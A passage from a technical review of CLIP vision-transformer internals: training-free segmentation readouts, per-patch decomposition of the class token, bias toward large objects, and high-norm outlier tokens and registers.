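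**MaskCLIP**, the method of Zhou, Loy and Dai, makes each patch attend only to itself:

$$\alpha_{ij} = 1 \text{ if } i=j, \text{ otherwise } 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j = P v_i$$

The idea comes from the convolutional encoder, where the image vector is exactly a weighted sum of the terms $P v_i$. Its dot product with a text vector $w_c$ is the same weighted sum of the dot products $w_c \cdot P v_i$, so if an image matches "dog", some of its positions must match "dog" on their own. *Adapting CLIP For Phrase Localization Without Further Training* (Li, Shakhnarovich and Yeh, 2022) reaches the same formula by giving every position its own class token that attends only to that position.

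The argument is looser for the vision transformer, because the residual and the MLP also contribute, but the change still raised ViT-B/16's score on PASCAL Context from 9.0 to 21.7. MaskCLIP's output for a patch depends only on that patch's token, so the information in that output must already have been in the token that entered the last layer. Some of that information may have come from other patches, because all the earlier layers mixed the tokens.

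Zhou, Loy and Dai gained a few more points by averaging predictions over patches with similar keys and by dropping labels that didn't reach a confidence of 0.5 on any patch. The averaging can cause large errors, and in one image it labelled every pixel as horse.

**CLIP Surgery**, from Li, Wang and colleagues, lets patches attend to one another again, but compares values with values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j(s\, v_i \cdot v_j)$$

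where $s$ is a scaling factor. A patch now collects from patches whose content resembles its own. The method also adds a second path from the seventh block onwards. The original path runs unchanged and supplies the inputs, while the second path adds up the outputs of the new attention and leaves out the MLPs. Most of the benefit comes from the last layer. On PASCAL Context, replacing only the last attention raised the difference between object and background from −16.7 to 29.1, and the full method reached 34.3. When the researchers replaced several attention layers without the separate path, the difference fell to −7.7, because each altered layer fed the next one inputs that it had never seen in training.

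Li, Wang and colleagues also found that the map for an empty string looks much like the map for a real label, so a patch's similarity to "dog" includes a part that has nothing to do with dogs. Their "feature surgery" estimates this part by averaging over the labels and subtracts it. This cleans up the map for a single label. But because it subtracts the same amount from every label's score at a patch, it can't change which label scores highest there, and it would leave the 88% in our example unchanged.

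**SCLIP** compares queries with queries and keys with keys, and adds the two sets of weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot q_j}{\sqrt d}\right) + \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{k_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

The matrix used for the comparison hardly matters. On the 21-category version of PASCAL VOC, SCLIP scored 59.1 with CLIP's own query and key matrices and 57.1 with a single random matrix, compared with 18.8 for plain CLIP. A random matrix could not group tokens by object unless tokens from the same object were already more similar to each other than to tokens from other objects when they entered the last layer, so they must have been.

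Wang and colleagues also tried other ways of localising the attention. Making each patch attend only to its best match lowered the score from 18.8 to 14.8, so the best match is usually in the wrong place, and diffuse attention is only part of the problem. Restricting the original attention to a 3 × 3 window gave 42.9, close to MaskCLIP's 43.4, but a 7 × 7 window gave only 28.1. Attention weights taken from layers 1, 3 or 5 of the 12-layer encoder gave 41.5 to 43.0, while those from layer 7 gave only 21.9, which shows that attention stops following object boundaries around the middle of the network.

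**ClearCLIP** uses query-query attention and drops both the residual and the MLP, leaving only the attention term:

$$z_i^{L} \;\to\; P\sum_j \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot q_j}{\sqrt d}\right) v_j$$

Lan and colleagues first tested the parts of the original last layer separately and together on COCO-Stuff. Attention alone scored 11.6, the residual alone 0.01, and the two combined 4.4. They conclude that the residual is the main source of noise and has lost local information.

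The noise is real, but the second half of that conclusion doesn't follow. The last layer computes every value vector from the residual, $z_i^{L-1}$. MaskCLIP gets a usable map from $P v_i$, so the information in that map must be in the residual too. The score of 0.01 shows that cosine similarity with text can't extract it from the residual.

Lan and colleagues' measurements explain why. The largest entries of the residual grow to nearly 90 times their early size by the last layer, and they are in the same few channels in most tokens. Two tokens with the entries (90, 1, 0) and (90, 0, 1), for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but it would be zero without the first entry. The value matrix can filter out such channels, while a cosine on the raw vectors gives them nearly all the weight.

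This also complicates the explanation for the earlier repairs. SCLIP adds two sets of attention weights, which roughly doubles the attention term relative to the residual. MaskCLIP and value-value attention enlarge it too. Some of their gains may therefore have come from drowning out the residual rather than from better mixing. Lan and colleagues' averages over five datasets separate the two effects:

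| Last-layer attention (ViT-B/16) | Residual and MLP kept | Residual and MLP dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Original query-key | 12.6 | 27.6 |
| Query-query | 27.3 | 37.5 |

Either change alone adds about 15 points, and the two together add 25, so bad mixing and a badly scaled residual lowered the score by about the same amount.

### Scores then and now

Lan and colleagues compiled the following COCO-Stuff scores in 2024. They are of historical interest. CLIP Surgery has no entry for the larger encoder.

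| Readout | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| MaskCLIP (2021) | 16.4 | 8.9 |
| CLIP Surgery (2023) | 21.9 | – |
| SCLIP (2023) | 22.4 | 13.1 |
| ClearCLIP (2024) | 23.9 | 19.9 |

Differences of a point or two mean little, because the papers prepare images differently. MaskCLIP's score on this benchmark is 12.5 in the original paper and 16.7 in Wang and colleagues' comparison. In SCLIP, the score ranged from 20.5 to 23.4 when only the image and window sizes changed.

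The right-hand column is more relevant to vision-language models because LLaVA uses a ViT-L/14. Every readout does worse on this larger encoder, and the ones that keep the residual do much worse. Lan and colleagues found that the residual has a far larger norm in ViT-L/14, which would explain why changing the attention alone fails on that model.

By April 2026, the best results came from changing earlier layers as well. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu, whose layer-by-layer measurements came up above, add three steps to existing readouts. They replace abnormal tokens with the average of their normal neighbours, give the residual path slightly more weight in the layers just before the last, and smooth the output using the ten attention heads (of 144) that best separate categories. With ViT-B/16, this lifts ClearCLIP from 24.0 to 25.8 on COCO-Stuff and from 39.2 to 42.7 on average over eight benchmarks.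 The highest average, 42.8, comes from adding the steps to ResCLIP, a method that borrows attention maps from earlier layers. (Their comparison table should not be used for CLIP Surgery: its entry repeats the scores of another method, GroupViT, in seven of eight columns.)

ClearCLIP gains by removing the residual from the last layer, while Zhou, Jiang and Zhu gain by strengthening it in earlier layers, 10 and 11 of ViT-B/16. The stronger residual protects local content from those layers' updates. The last layer then has to translate that content into the text space, which its residual can't do. When Zhou, Jiang and Zhu also strengthened the residual in layer 9, their scores fell slightly.

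The repairs don't work on every contrastive encoder. On SigLIP, which ends in an attention-pooling module instead of a linear projection, ClearCLIP lowered the average over five datasets from 22.1 to 2.3. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu suggest that the modified last layer gives the pooling module inputs unlike those it was trained on. Their method raised the average to 26.9. A bad text map can therefore result from a mismatch between the readout and the architecture, even when the tokens contain a lot of local detail.

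### The logit lens on an ImageNet classifier

Joseph's labelling of the cat and the toilet, described earlier, used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate vector. In an ImageNet classifier, that layer's 1,000 fixed categories take the place of the text labels. Joseph, working with Neel Nanda in 2024, drew each patch's top category as an emoji, and in the late layers the emojis formed rough segmentation maps. At the input to the ninth block, the cat's patches were already labelled as an animal, but the label was dog. It changed to cat one block later.

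The fixed list caused familiar errors. The lens labelled the centre of a green apple "bagel" and a group of children "abaya", a type of robe. ImageNet has few categories for people, so the list had no suitable label for the children.

The maps left the question open for CLIP because they were preliminary results from a different kind of encoder. The equivalent readout on CLIP's last layer is the plain map, which scores 4.4 and tends to label the background with the object's name. Joseph's list of open problems includes running the logit lens on a small version of CLIP and finding out why patches in CLIP's upper layers store global information.

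Vilas and colleagues found that most patch tokens in the last block match the image's class. Different regions of the cat-and-toilet picture got different labels, however, which suggests that the tokens don't all share one label. This evidence is weakened by the possibility that the toilet patches got their label partly from the bathroom around them.

Zhou, Jiang and Zhu's layer-by-layer comparison with text, described earlier, was close to a logit lens on CLIP. They passed the tokens from each layer directly through a modified last block that had no residual connection or MLP and let each patch attend only to itself. The match with text kept improving with depth, so CLIP's patch tokens can be matched to words by the late layers, as long as the last block doesn't mix them.

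### What a good map is evidence for

A good map obtained after modifying CLIP shows that local content is recoverable from its tokens. Whether the unmodified model passes that content on depends on which states the next network takes as input. A network that takes CLIP's final patch tokens gets the mixed versions, including the residual, while one that takes the tokens from just before the last layer gets exactly what MaskCLIP uses. LLaVA's developers tried both. In either case, the map doesn't show whether a language model uses the content.

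The readouts with the highest scores give the weakest evidence about individual tokens. MaskCLIP changes only the last layer and labels each patch from its own token, so a correct label is evidence about that token. SCLIP and ClearCLIP average over similar patches, and a patch with no recognisable content of its own can get the right label from the rest of the object. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu's method also alters earlier layers, so its map is based on states that CLIP never produces in normal use.

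Cropping can make the tokens look more local than they are. Most of these scores come from sliding a window over an enlarged image, and a token can't receive information from outside its window. When the image's shorter side is 448 pixels, a 224-pixel window covers at most a quarter of the image. *Sparse Attention* instead encodes the whole image in one pass, which is better for finding where an encoder stores information. Lu and colleagues show that one pass can produce both the normal class token and MaskCLIP-style patch tokens, using an attention mask in the last layer that lets each patch attend only to itself.

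None of the repairs removes context that earlier layers have already mixed in. If a patch of lawn next to the dog is labeled "dog", researchers can use the same control as for a probe, painting out the dog and computing the map again. If the label changes to "grass", the information probably came from the dog, although the painted area also changes the context available to the other patches.

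## Tracing what each patch adds to the summary of the whole image

The methods so far start from the patch tokens. We can also work backwards from the class token, which summarizes the image and is the only vector that CLIP compares with captions. Every layer adds to the class token without overwriting it, so we can split its final state into contributions from each patch and trace a match with "dog" back to those patches. Gandelsman and colleagues did this for CLIP in 2023. In July 2026, *TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues) turned the same contributions into local features.

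### Writing the class token as a sum

Take the two update steps for the class token and substitute each layer into the next:

$$z_0^{L} = z_0^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} a_0^{\ell} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} m_0^{\ell}$$

The starting state $z_0^0$ is the same for every image, so only the attention terms and the MLP terms can contain anything about a particular picture. Each attention term is, as before, a sum over heads and source tokens. The earlier equations left out the layer normalisation (LN) that CLIP applies to each token before attention. It acts on one source token at a time, so it simply stays inside that token's term. Multiplying by the projection $W_{\text{img}}$ then gives the contribution of token $j$ through head $h$ of layer $\ell$:

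$$c_j^{\ell,h} = W_{\text{img}}\,\alpha_{0j}^{\ell,h}\, W^{\ell,h}\,\text{LN}(z_j^{\ell-1})$$

This is a vector in the space that images share with text, so we can compare it with the vector for "dog".

CLIP also normalises the class token's final state just before the projection. This step is harder to divide up because it acts on the whole sum. With $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ as the mean and variance of the entries of $x$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ as learned vectors, we can write it as

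$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{\gamma}{s}\odot x + \left(\beta - \frac{\mu}{s}\,\gamma\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$$

Gandelsman and colleagues run the image through the model, record $\mu$ and $s$, and treat them as constants. The normalisation is then a scaling, which they absorb into $W_{\text{img}}$, plus an offset, which they divide equally among the attention terms. All the terms add up exactly to the image vector before CLIP scales it to length one.

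The decomposition treats $s$ as fixed, but deleting a large term from the class token would change $s$ and every other contribution. It therefore describes how the model computed this summary, but doesn't predict what the summary would be without a given patch.

The 336-pixel encoder has 24 layers × 16 heads × 577 tokens = 221,568 attention terms per image. Summing them over tokens gives one vector per head. Summing them over layers and heads instead gives one vector $c_j$ per patch, and $c_j \cdot w_{\text{dog}}$ is how much patch $j$ adds to the image's match with "dog" (before the final scaling).

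### An example with two patches and two heads

Suppose the shared space had only two dimensions, one for "dog" and one for "grass", and the image had two patches, one on the dog's flank and one on the lawn. Each cell below is a head's attention weight on a patch times the value vector the head computes from that patch, after projection. The remaining weight (0.1 in head 1 and 0.3 in head 2) goes to the class token, whose value we set to zero.

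| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum over heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog patch | 0.7 × (4, 0) = (2.8, 0) | 0.1 × (0, 6) = (0, 0.6) | (2.8, 0.6) |
| Lawn patch | 0.2 × (1, 1) = (0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 × (0, 3) = (0, 1.8) | (0.2, 2.0) |
| Sum over patches | (3.0, 0.2) | (0, 2.4) | (3.0, 2.6) |

The attention step adds (3.0, 2.6) to the class token. The dog patch contributes 2.8 of the 3.0 for "dog", all through head 1.

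The attention weights change which label the dog patch matches. Its two value vectors add up to (4, 6) without the weights, which matches "grass" better than "dog", but its weighted contribution is (2.8, 0.6), which matches "dog". The label changes because the two heads give the patch different weights. A single weight for the whole patch would change the vector's length but not its direction, so the label would stay the same.

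### Late layers and specialised heads

Gandelsman and colleagues applied the method to OpenCLIP models, open reproductions of CLIP trained on the public LAION-2B dataset. To test which components matter, they replaced a component's contribution to the class token with its average over ImageNet's validation images. They then measured how well the model still classified ImageNet images without training on ImageNet's labels.

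Replacing the contributions of all the MLPs lowered ViT-L/14's accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Also replacing what the class token contributes to itself through attention lowered it to 73.87%. Replacing the contributions of the attention layers before the last four made little difference too, but accuracy fell drastically when the researchers also replaced those of the last four. Almost everything in the summary that distinguishes one image from another therefore comes from patch tokens in layers 21 to 24.

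The first 20 layers still run normally during this test, and they build the patch tokens that the last four layers use. The test removes only what the first 20 layers write directly into the class token.

Next, the researchers used an algorithm called TextSpan to label the 64 heads in these four layers. For each head, TextSpan compares the head's contributions over many images with a pool of 3,498 descriptions, most of them generated by ChatGPT. It picks the description whose direction captures the most variation in the contributions across images, removes that direction from both the contributions and the remaining descriptions, and repeats. When the researchers kept only 60 such directions per head and averaged out everything else, ViT-L/14 still reached 72.77% accuracy.

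Many heads had a recognisable theme. The top descriptions for one head were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". Other heads' lists contained colours, numbers of people, or places such as Cyprus and the Arizona desert. But some lists had no theme. One head's top five descriptions were of dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such heads may have no coherent role, a role that the pool of descriptions doesn't cover, or a role only in combination with other heads.

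A list of descriptions shows what a head's output correlates with, which may differ from how the head affects the model's predictions. The Waterbirds dataset allows a stronger test. It contains photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, and models tend to misclassify birds on the wrong background. The researchers used the lists to pick out by hand the heads concerned with location, then replaced those heads' contributions with averages. As a control, they removed ten random heads five times and kept the best result. The table gives the intact model's accuracy on the worst-affected combination of bird and background, and the change in percentage points after each kind of removal.

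| Encoder | Accuracy with all heads | Change after removing location heads | Change after removing random heads (best of five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | +11.9 | +6.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | +25.2 | +10.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | +6.1 | −0.2 |

For ViT-L/14, this is good evidence that the labels are meaningful. But removing random heads also gained 10 points, so the labels account for about 15 points of the 25-point gain. On the other two encoders, they account for 5 or 6 points.

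### From heatmaps to local features

Summing each patch's contributions over heads and layers gives a heatmap of how much each patch adds to the image's match with a description. Gandelsman and colleagues tested these heatmaps on 4,276 ImageNet images with object masks. For each image, they made a heatmap for the name of its class, subtracted the average heatmap over all ImageNet classes, and applied a threshold to separate the object from the background. The heatmaps scored 54.5 mIoU, compared with 47.5 for the best earlier explanation method in the comparison and 43.8 for raw attention weights, which don't depend on the description. These were the best results of their kind in 2023, but the task was easy by later standards because the correct label was given and most images show one main object.

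Researchers can also map what each patch contributes through a single head. For a photograph of Paris, the top description for one location head was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches that contributed to it showed the Eiffel Tower.

TraceCLIP keeps the contributions of each layer separate and treats them as features of the patch. With $A_{0i}$ for the attention weight from the class token to patch $i$, and $W_{OV}$ for the head's matrix, the feature for one layer is

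$$C_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_{\text{proj}}\left(A_{0i}^{h}\, W_{OV}^{h}\,\text{LN}(x_i)\right)$$

This is $c_j^{\ell,h}$ summed over heads, without the final normalisation. Liu and colleagues compared it with two other ways of reading the same patches on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with boxes around the objects. For region accuracy, they averaged the features inside an object's box and checked whether the closest category name was correct. For pointing accuracy, they checked whether the patch that best matched a category's name lay inside the box.

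| Feature | Region accuracy, ViT-B/16 | Region accuracy, ViT-L/14 | Pointing accuracy, ViT-B/16 | Pointing accuracy, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final patch tokens | 11.3% | 8.7% | 19.9% | 14.0% |
| Last-layer values | 8.4% | 7.4% | 21.8% | 26.4% |
| Contributions, fourth layer from the end | 7.9% | 35.8% | 38.4% | 60.8% |
| Contributions, second layer from the end | 37.0% | 42.8% | 62.7% | 64.9% |
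| Contributions, last layer | 43.1% | 47.1% | 65.7% | 68.9% |

Although the larger encoder's final patch tokens are worse than the smaller one's, its patch contributions are better, so its poor text maps in the previous section don't mean that its patches contain less information about objects.

The last-layer values and the last-layer contributions come from the same token states. The contributions differ only in the attention weights, which change the mix of heads, as in the worked example, and give some patches more influence on the average over a box. These weights depend on the class token's query, and by the last layer the class token contains information from the whole image. Some of the gain may therefore come from information in the class token about which patches are important. This makes a high score for $C_i$ weaker evidence about the patch token alone than the term "local feature"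 suggests.

Liu and colleagues also tested the steps of the last layer separately. On ViT-B/16, the patches' ordinary attention output had a region accuracy of 35.7%, which fell to 15.1% after adding the residual and to 11.3% after the MLP. When they gave every patch the same average MLP output, accuracy was 10.6%, so differences between the patches' MLP updates cause little of the drop. This agrees with Lan and colleagues' finding that the residual obscures local content when patches are compared with text.

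The contributions look much less impressive on segmentation. When used directly to label each patch, they averaged 25.6 mIoU over five datasets with ViT-B/16. Plain last-layer values scored slightly higher, at 26.3, while final patch tokens scored 11.9. The experiments don't explain why the values do so well here but so badly on COCO regions. The segmentation pipeline may process them differently before comparing them with text, and it also slides a window over enlarged images.

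The full method uses the contributions only as a guide. It labels each patch by its contribution, then treats the patches as a grid in which a step between neighbours counts as longer if their labels differ and both were assigned with high confidence. The length of the shortest path between two patches limits how much information they can exchange, and the method combines this limit with ClearCLIP's query-query attention. This raises the average from 37.5 with query-query attention alone to 39.8.

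| Method | ViT-B/16, five datasets without background | ViT-B/16, three with background | ViT-L/14, five without background | ViT-L/14, three with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 12.6 | 9.8 | 5.4 | – |
| ClearCLIP | 37.5 | 39.1 | 34.5 | 35.5 |
| NACLIP | 38.2 | 41.4 | – | – |
| TraceCLIP | 39.8 | 42.7 | 39.0 | 38.4 |

NACLIP is the strongest earlier method in this comparison for ViT-B/16. The comparison leaves out the method of Zhou, Jiang and Zhu, which had averaged 42.8 over eight benchmarks by April 2026. TraceCLIP averages 40.9 over its own eight benchmarks. The two papers may use different image preprocessing, but TraceCLIP isn't clearly the best readout available.

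*What does CLIP see per token?* (Khan and Lee, 2026) complicates the claim that final patch tokens locate objects badly. It compares the final patch tokens of ViT-B/32 directly with the text encoder's state for a single word. On ImageNet-S, which provides masks for ImageNet objects, the best-matching patch lay on the object in 77.5% of cases, compared with 57.5% for CLIP Surgery. Liu and colleagues' figure for final patch tokens was 19.9%. Khan and Lee used a different encoder and images that usually have one prominent object, and they averaged the maps from 25 shifted copies of each image. Their text vectors also differ, since they used the state for a single word, while CLIP's training uses only the text encoder's summary of the whole caption. It isn't known which difference matters most, so the 19.9% from one readout on one dataset shouldn't be taken as a general measure of what final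 patch tokens contain.

### Credit goes to the last carrier

A contribution measures what a patch adds to the class token, which can be much less than the patch token holds. In the worked example, head 2 computes a value of 6 for "grass" from the dog patch, but only 0.6 reaches the class token. A patch with an attention weight of zero would contribute nothing, whatever its token contained. A vision-language model that takes patch tokens as input could still use the information in that token.

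A patch can also get credit for information that came from elsewhere. The lawn patch adds 0.2 to "dog". If it had picked this up from the dog patch in layer 10, the decomposition would still credit the lawn, because it starts from the lawn token's state just before the class token attends to it and doesn't trace how that state formed. Tokens have 20 layers in which to mix information before the four that write most of the summary. Vilas and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, show how much a supervised transformer can depend on such mixing. Outlier tokens are a particular concern because they can draw much of the class token's attention to plain background, although register tokens reduce this effect.

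Gandelsman and colleagues list as a limitation that they measure only direct effects. The pointing results suggest that information doesn't usually move far across the image, because in about two thirds of cases the patch with the strongest contribution lies inside the object's box. But that patch may have received its information from another part of the object or from the scene.

Tracing information to its source requires an intervention. For example, we could stop all other patches from attending to the dog's patches in the first 20 layers and recompute the contributions. If the lawn's contribution to "dog" disappeared, the lawn's patches had been carrying information from the dog's patches. If it stayed, the encoder had probably inferred "dog" from the lawn itself.

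### Images with several objects

CLIP scales the sum of all contributions to length one, so objects in the same image compete. Suppose that object $k$ contributes a vector of length $g_k$ in the direction of its own name, and that the names are at right angles to one another. The image's similarity to object $k$ is then

$$\cos(u, w_k) = \frac{g_k}{\sqrt{\sum_m g_m^2}}$$

If the text vectors for different objects were at right angles, one object alone would score 1, and four equal objects would score 0.5 each. If one of the four contributed three times as much as each of the others, it would score 0.87 and they would score 0.29. Real text vectors aren't at right angles, but *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) still reports that the more objects an image contains, the further its vector lies from the name of any one of them. With more than six to eight objects, the image's vector is about as close to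 those names as the vector of a random-noise image is.

For *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) rendered about 190,000 images with two to five objects from a set of 72, making one object in each image larger than the rest and varying that object's position. They then compared each image's vector with the vectors of single-object pictures and recorded which of the image's objects was the closest match. They repeated the test on COCO photographs, using single-object pictures from another dataset or the objects' names. The table gives the share of matches that went to the largest of four objects, which would be 25% without any bias.

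| Model | Rendered images | COCO, matched to pictures | COCO, matched to names |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 65.2% | 43.0% | 51.5% |
| CLIP trained on LAION | 85.5% | 39.4% | 45.5% |
| CLIP trained on DataComp | 85.2% | 36.7% | 46.6% |
| SigLIP | 77.7% | 36.6% | 47.1% |

The bias appears in every model, but it is much weaker in photographs than in rendered images. The photographs are the better guide to the size of the effect, because the figures for rendered images seem to rest on few cases. The four shares for OpenAI's model (65.22, 17.39, 8.70 and 8.70%) exactly match 15, 4, 2 and 2 images out of 23, and those for the LAION model fit a total of 110.

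Since this test records only which object wins, it can make a modest advantage look like a large one, and the losing object may still be represented in the summary. Abbasi and colleagues also trained single-layer classifiers on the image vectors. For images with one large and one small object, the classifiers for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 identified the large object in 99.8% of cases and the small one in 41.3%, while guessing would give 1.4%. With four small objects, the scores for each fell to between 15% and 20%. These scores are hard to interpret because, if the numbering of the small objects is arbitrary, a classifier has no basis for choosing which one to name.

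*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found a similar decline on rendered scenes of simple shapes. The accuracy of linear probes that read the objects' attributes from the image vector fell from about 0.9 with two objects to 0.6 with many, which is still well above chance. The image vector retains some information about the smaller objects, though less of it, and comparing the vector with text uses that information poorly.

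Abbasi and colleagues attribute the bias to patch counts, since a larger object covers more patches and so has more chances to contribute to the class token. To support this, they added up the class token's attention over each object in 8,000 images with one large and two small objects, and found that the large object received more. The large object would receive more even if the class token attended equally to every patch, so the result can't show whether large objects get more attention per patch.

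The training captions may also be a cause. In a sample of 200,000 LAION images, Abbasi and colleagues found that captions tend to mention the largest object early. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) attributes a related fault to training on web captions: CLIP encodes the most prominent object together with its surroundings. In one photograph, CLIP's map for "motorcycle" included the person, and its map for "person" barely responded to the person.

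The decomposition could separate the effect of an object's area from how much each of its patches adds. Suppose the dog covers 36 patches and a ball next to it covers four. If each of the ball's patches adds as much to "ball" as each of the dog's patches adds to "dog", area alone explains why the summary matches "dog" more strongly. If the ball's patches add less, area is only part of the explanation, and another plausible cause is that captions name the dog first.

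## Finding patch tokens that hold information about the whole image

When a patch of plain lawn gets credit for an image's match with "dog", its token may be an outlier, one of the few with unusually large norms. If the encoder stores information about objects in such tokens, we will miss it if we study only the object's own patches. To check, we need to find the outliers among several hundred tokens and test what they contain. Most evidence on their content comes from DINOv2, and only some of it applies to CLIP.

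### Choosing a cutoff

The norm of a token is the length of its vector, $\|z\| = \sqrt{\sum_k z_k^2}$. It matters where in the encoder we measure it. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the output tokens before the final layer normalisation, because that step rescales every token and would hide most of the differences. In DINOv2's large model, the largest norms drop in the last layer even before that step, so *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) looks for outliers one layer earlier.

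Researchers use three main cutoffs for token norms. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) uses a hand-picked cutoff of 150 for DINOv2-giant, where most patch tokens have norms between 0 and 100 and 2.37% exceed 150. Baxevanakis and colleagues take the top 2% of norms in each model. Neo and colleagues flag tokens with norms more than two standard deviations above the mean, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues apply the same rule to three vision-language models.

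Suppose an image has 576 patch tokens. In one model, 570 of them have norms that follow a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and six outliers have norms of 500. A second model has no outliers, and a third has the same six outliers but all its norms are four times smaller. If every image looks like this, the rules flag the following number of tokens per image:

| Model | Norm above 150 | Top 2% of norms | Two standard deviations above the mean |
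|---|---|---|---|
| Six outliers | 6 | 11.5 | 6 |
| No outliers | 0 | 11.5 | 13 |
| Six outliers, all norms four times smaller | 0 | 11.5 | 6 |

The top-2% rule flags an average of about 11.5 of an image's 576 tokens, even in a model without outliers. In the first model, almost half of the tokens it flags are ordinary. The fixed cutoff works only on the scale of the model it was chosen for. For example, Jiang and colleagues use 150 for DINOv2 but 75 for OpenCLIP.

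The two-standard-deviation rule adapts to the scale, and real outliers help it by stretching the standard deviation until ordinary tokens fall below the cutoff. In the first model above, the cutoff is about 148. If outliers are too common, however, they raise the cutoff above themselves. For two tight groups of norms a distance $d$ apart, with a share $p$ of outliers, the outliers pass only if

$$d\,(1-p) > 2d\sqrt{p(1-p)} \quad\Leftrightarrow\quad p < \tfrac{1}{5}$$

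In LLaVA-1.5, Neo and colleagues' rule flags 3.1 of the 576 tokens on average. It would flag 13 if the norms followed a bell curve, which suggests that a few extreme tokens set the cutoff. But they measured the norms after the adapter, which may scale some tokens more than others, so the flagged tokens may not have the largest norms in CLIP's own output.

Plotting the token norms before applying any rule helps show whether there is a natural place for a cutoff. Baxevanakis and colleagues plotted them for 5,000 ImageNet images. The norms from OpenCLIP-B formed two separate humps, so a cutoff can go in the gap between them. The norms from DeiT3-S, a small supervised transformer, formed one hump with a long tail, and those from DINOv2-B formed one narrow hump, so a cutoff for either of these models is arbitrary.

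Another way to find these tokens is to measure how much attention they receive. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP's ViT-L/14 with 256 patch tokens and found that two or three tokens per image had extreme norms and received a large share of the attention from all other tokens. At the fourteenth of the 24 layers, they flag a patch token if the class token attends to it at least as much as to itself. They then mask the flagged token, rerun the layers from the tenth onwards and repeat the check. Each time, another token takes its place, in a roughly fixed order. Counting the outliers in an unmodified image therefore underestimates how many tokens could become outliers.

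Tokens that receive high attention don't always have high norms. In DINOv2-L, Baxevanakis and colleagues found tokens that stood out in the class token's attention map but had ordinary norms.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, found that tokens that clash with their surroundings can have unusually low norms in OpenAI's CLIP and in OpenCLIP. This seems to contradict the high norms that others report for OpenCLIP, but the difference may come from where the norms are measured. Baxevanakis and colleagues report that in OpenCLIP-B, the tokens with large output norms have unusually small norms among the last layer's queries, keys and values. Chen and colleagues normally take CLIP's features from those values, as MaskCLIP does. A search for outliers in the value vectors should therefore check for both unusually low and unusually high norms.

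### What outliers contain in DINOv2

In 2023, Darcet and colleagues studied DINOv2-giant, which has 40 layers. Its outlier tokens began to separate from the other tokens around layer 15 and appeared only after a third of the training. Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them. The original DINO had none, while OpenCLIP and the supervised DeiT-III had them even at the smaller base size.

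Outliers appeared on patches that closely resembled their four neighbours, often in plain background. They were also more common near the border of the image, where photographs tend to show background. At some positions in the released DINOv2 model, more than 20% of tokens were outliers. Part of this positional pattern was an unintended effect of the training code, which shrank the grid of position embeddings without smoothing it and left vertical stripes.

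Darcet and colleagues then trained linear probes on single tokens. For image classification, they picked one token at random from each image, either an outlier or an ordinary patch token, and gave the probe only that token.

| Probe on one DINOv2-giant token | Ordinary patch token | Outlier token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position in the grid | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Average distance from the correct position | 0.79 | 5.09 | – |
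| Error in reconstructing the patch's pixels | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet category | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft model | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Car model | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

The pixel result is stronger evidence than it looks, because the probe did worse on the outliers even though uniform patches like theirs, such as even sky, should be easier to reconstruct than a patch of fur. The outlier tokens must have lost information that was easy to keep, or at least hold it in a form that a linear probe can't read. The position result is harder to interpret, because outliers lie in particular parts of the image, while ordinary tokens lie everywhere.

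Outliers beat ordinary tokens by only 3.2 points on ImageNet, compared with 62 points on aircraft. A likely reason is that the background often helps identify the category on ImageNet, where a patch of water suggests a fish or a boat. A patch of runway gives little indication of which aircraft is on it, so if an outlier from a patch of plain background can be used to identify the aircraft, it must contain information from elsewhere in the image.

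Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process global information. To give the models somewhere else to put this information, they added extra tokens called registers and trained the models from scratch. Registers belong to no patch, start from a learned vector and are discarded at the end. A single register removed the visible artefacts, and the four that they normally used increased the computation needed to run the model by less than 2%.

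The register took over the outliers' role of holding information about the whole image, which freed the few patches that the model had been reusing. On the aircraft images, a probe on the register scored 71.1%, close to the 73.3% that a probe on an outlier scored in a model without registers. The local content of the other patches barely changed. A probe recovered the position of non-outlier patches in 66.3% of cases without registers and 65.8% with them.

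### Trained registers do little for OpenCLIP

All of those probes used DINOv2. For CLIP, the 2023 evidence comes from a ViT-B/16 that Darcet and colleagues trained with OpenCLIP's code, with and without registers. Registers removed the large norms there too, but helped much less. In the table, object discovery refers to LOST, which finds an object without labels by starting from a patch that resembles few others and growing a region around it.

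| Task | DINOv2, without → with registers | OpenCLIP, without → with registers |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation on ADE20k (mIoU) | 46.6 → 47.9 | 26.6 → 26.7 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.378 → 0.366 | 0.702 → 0.661 |
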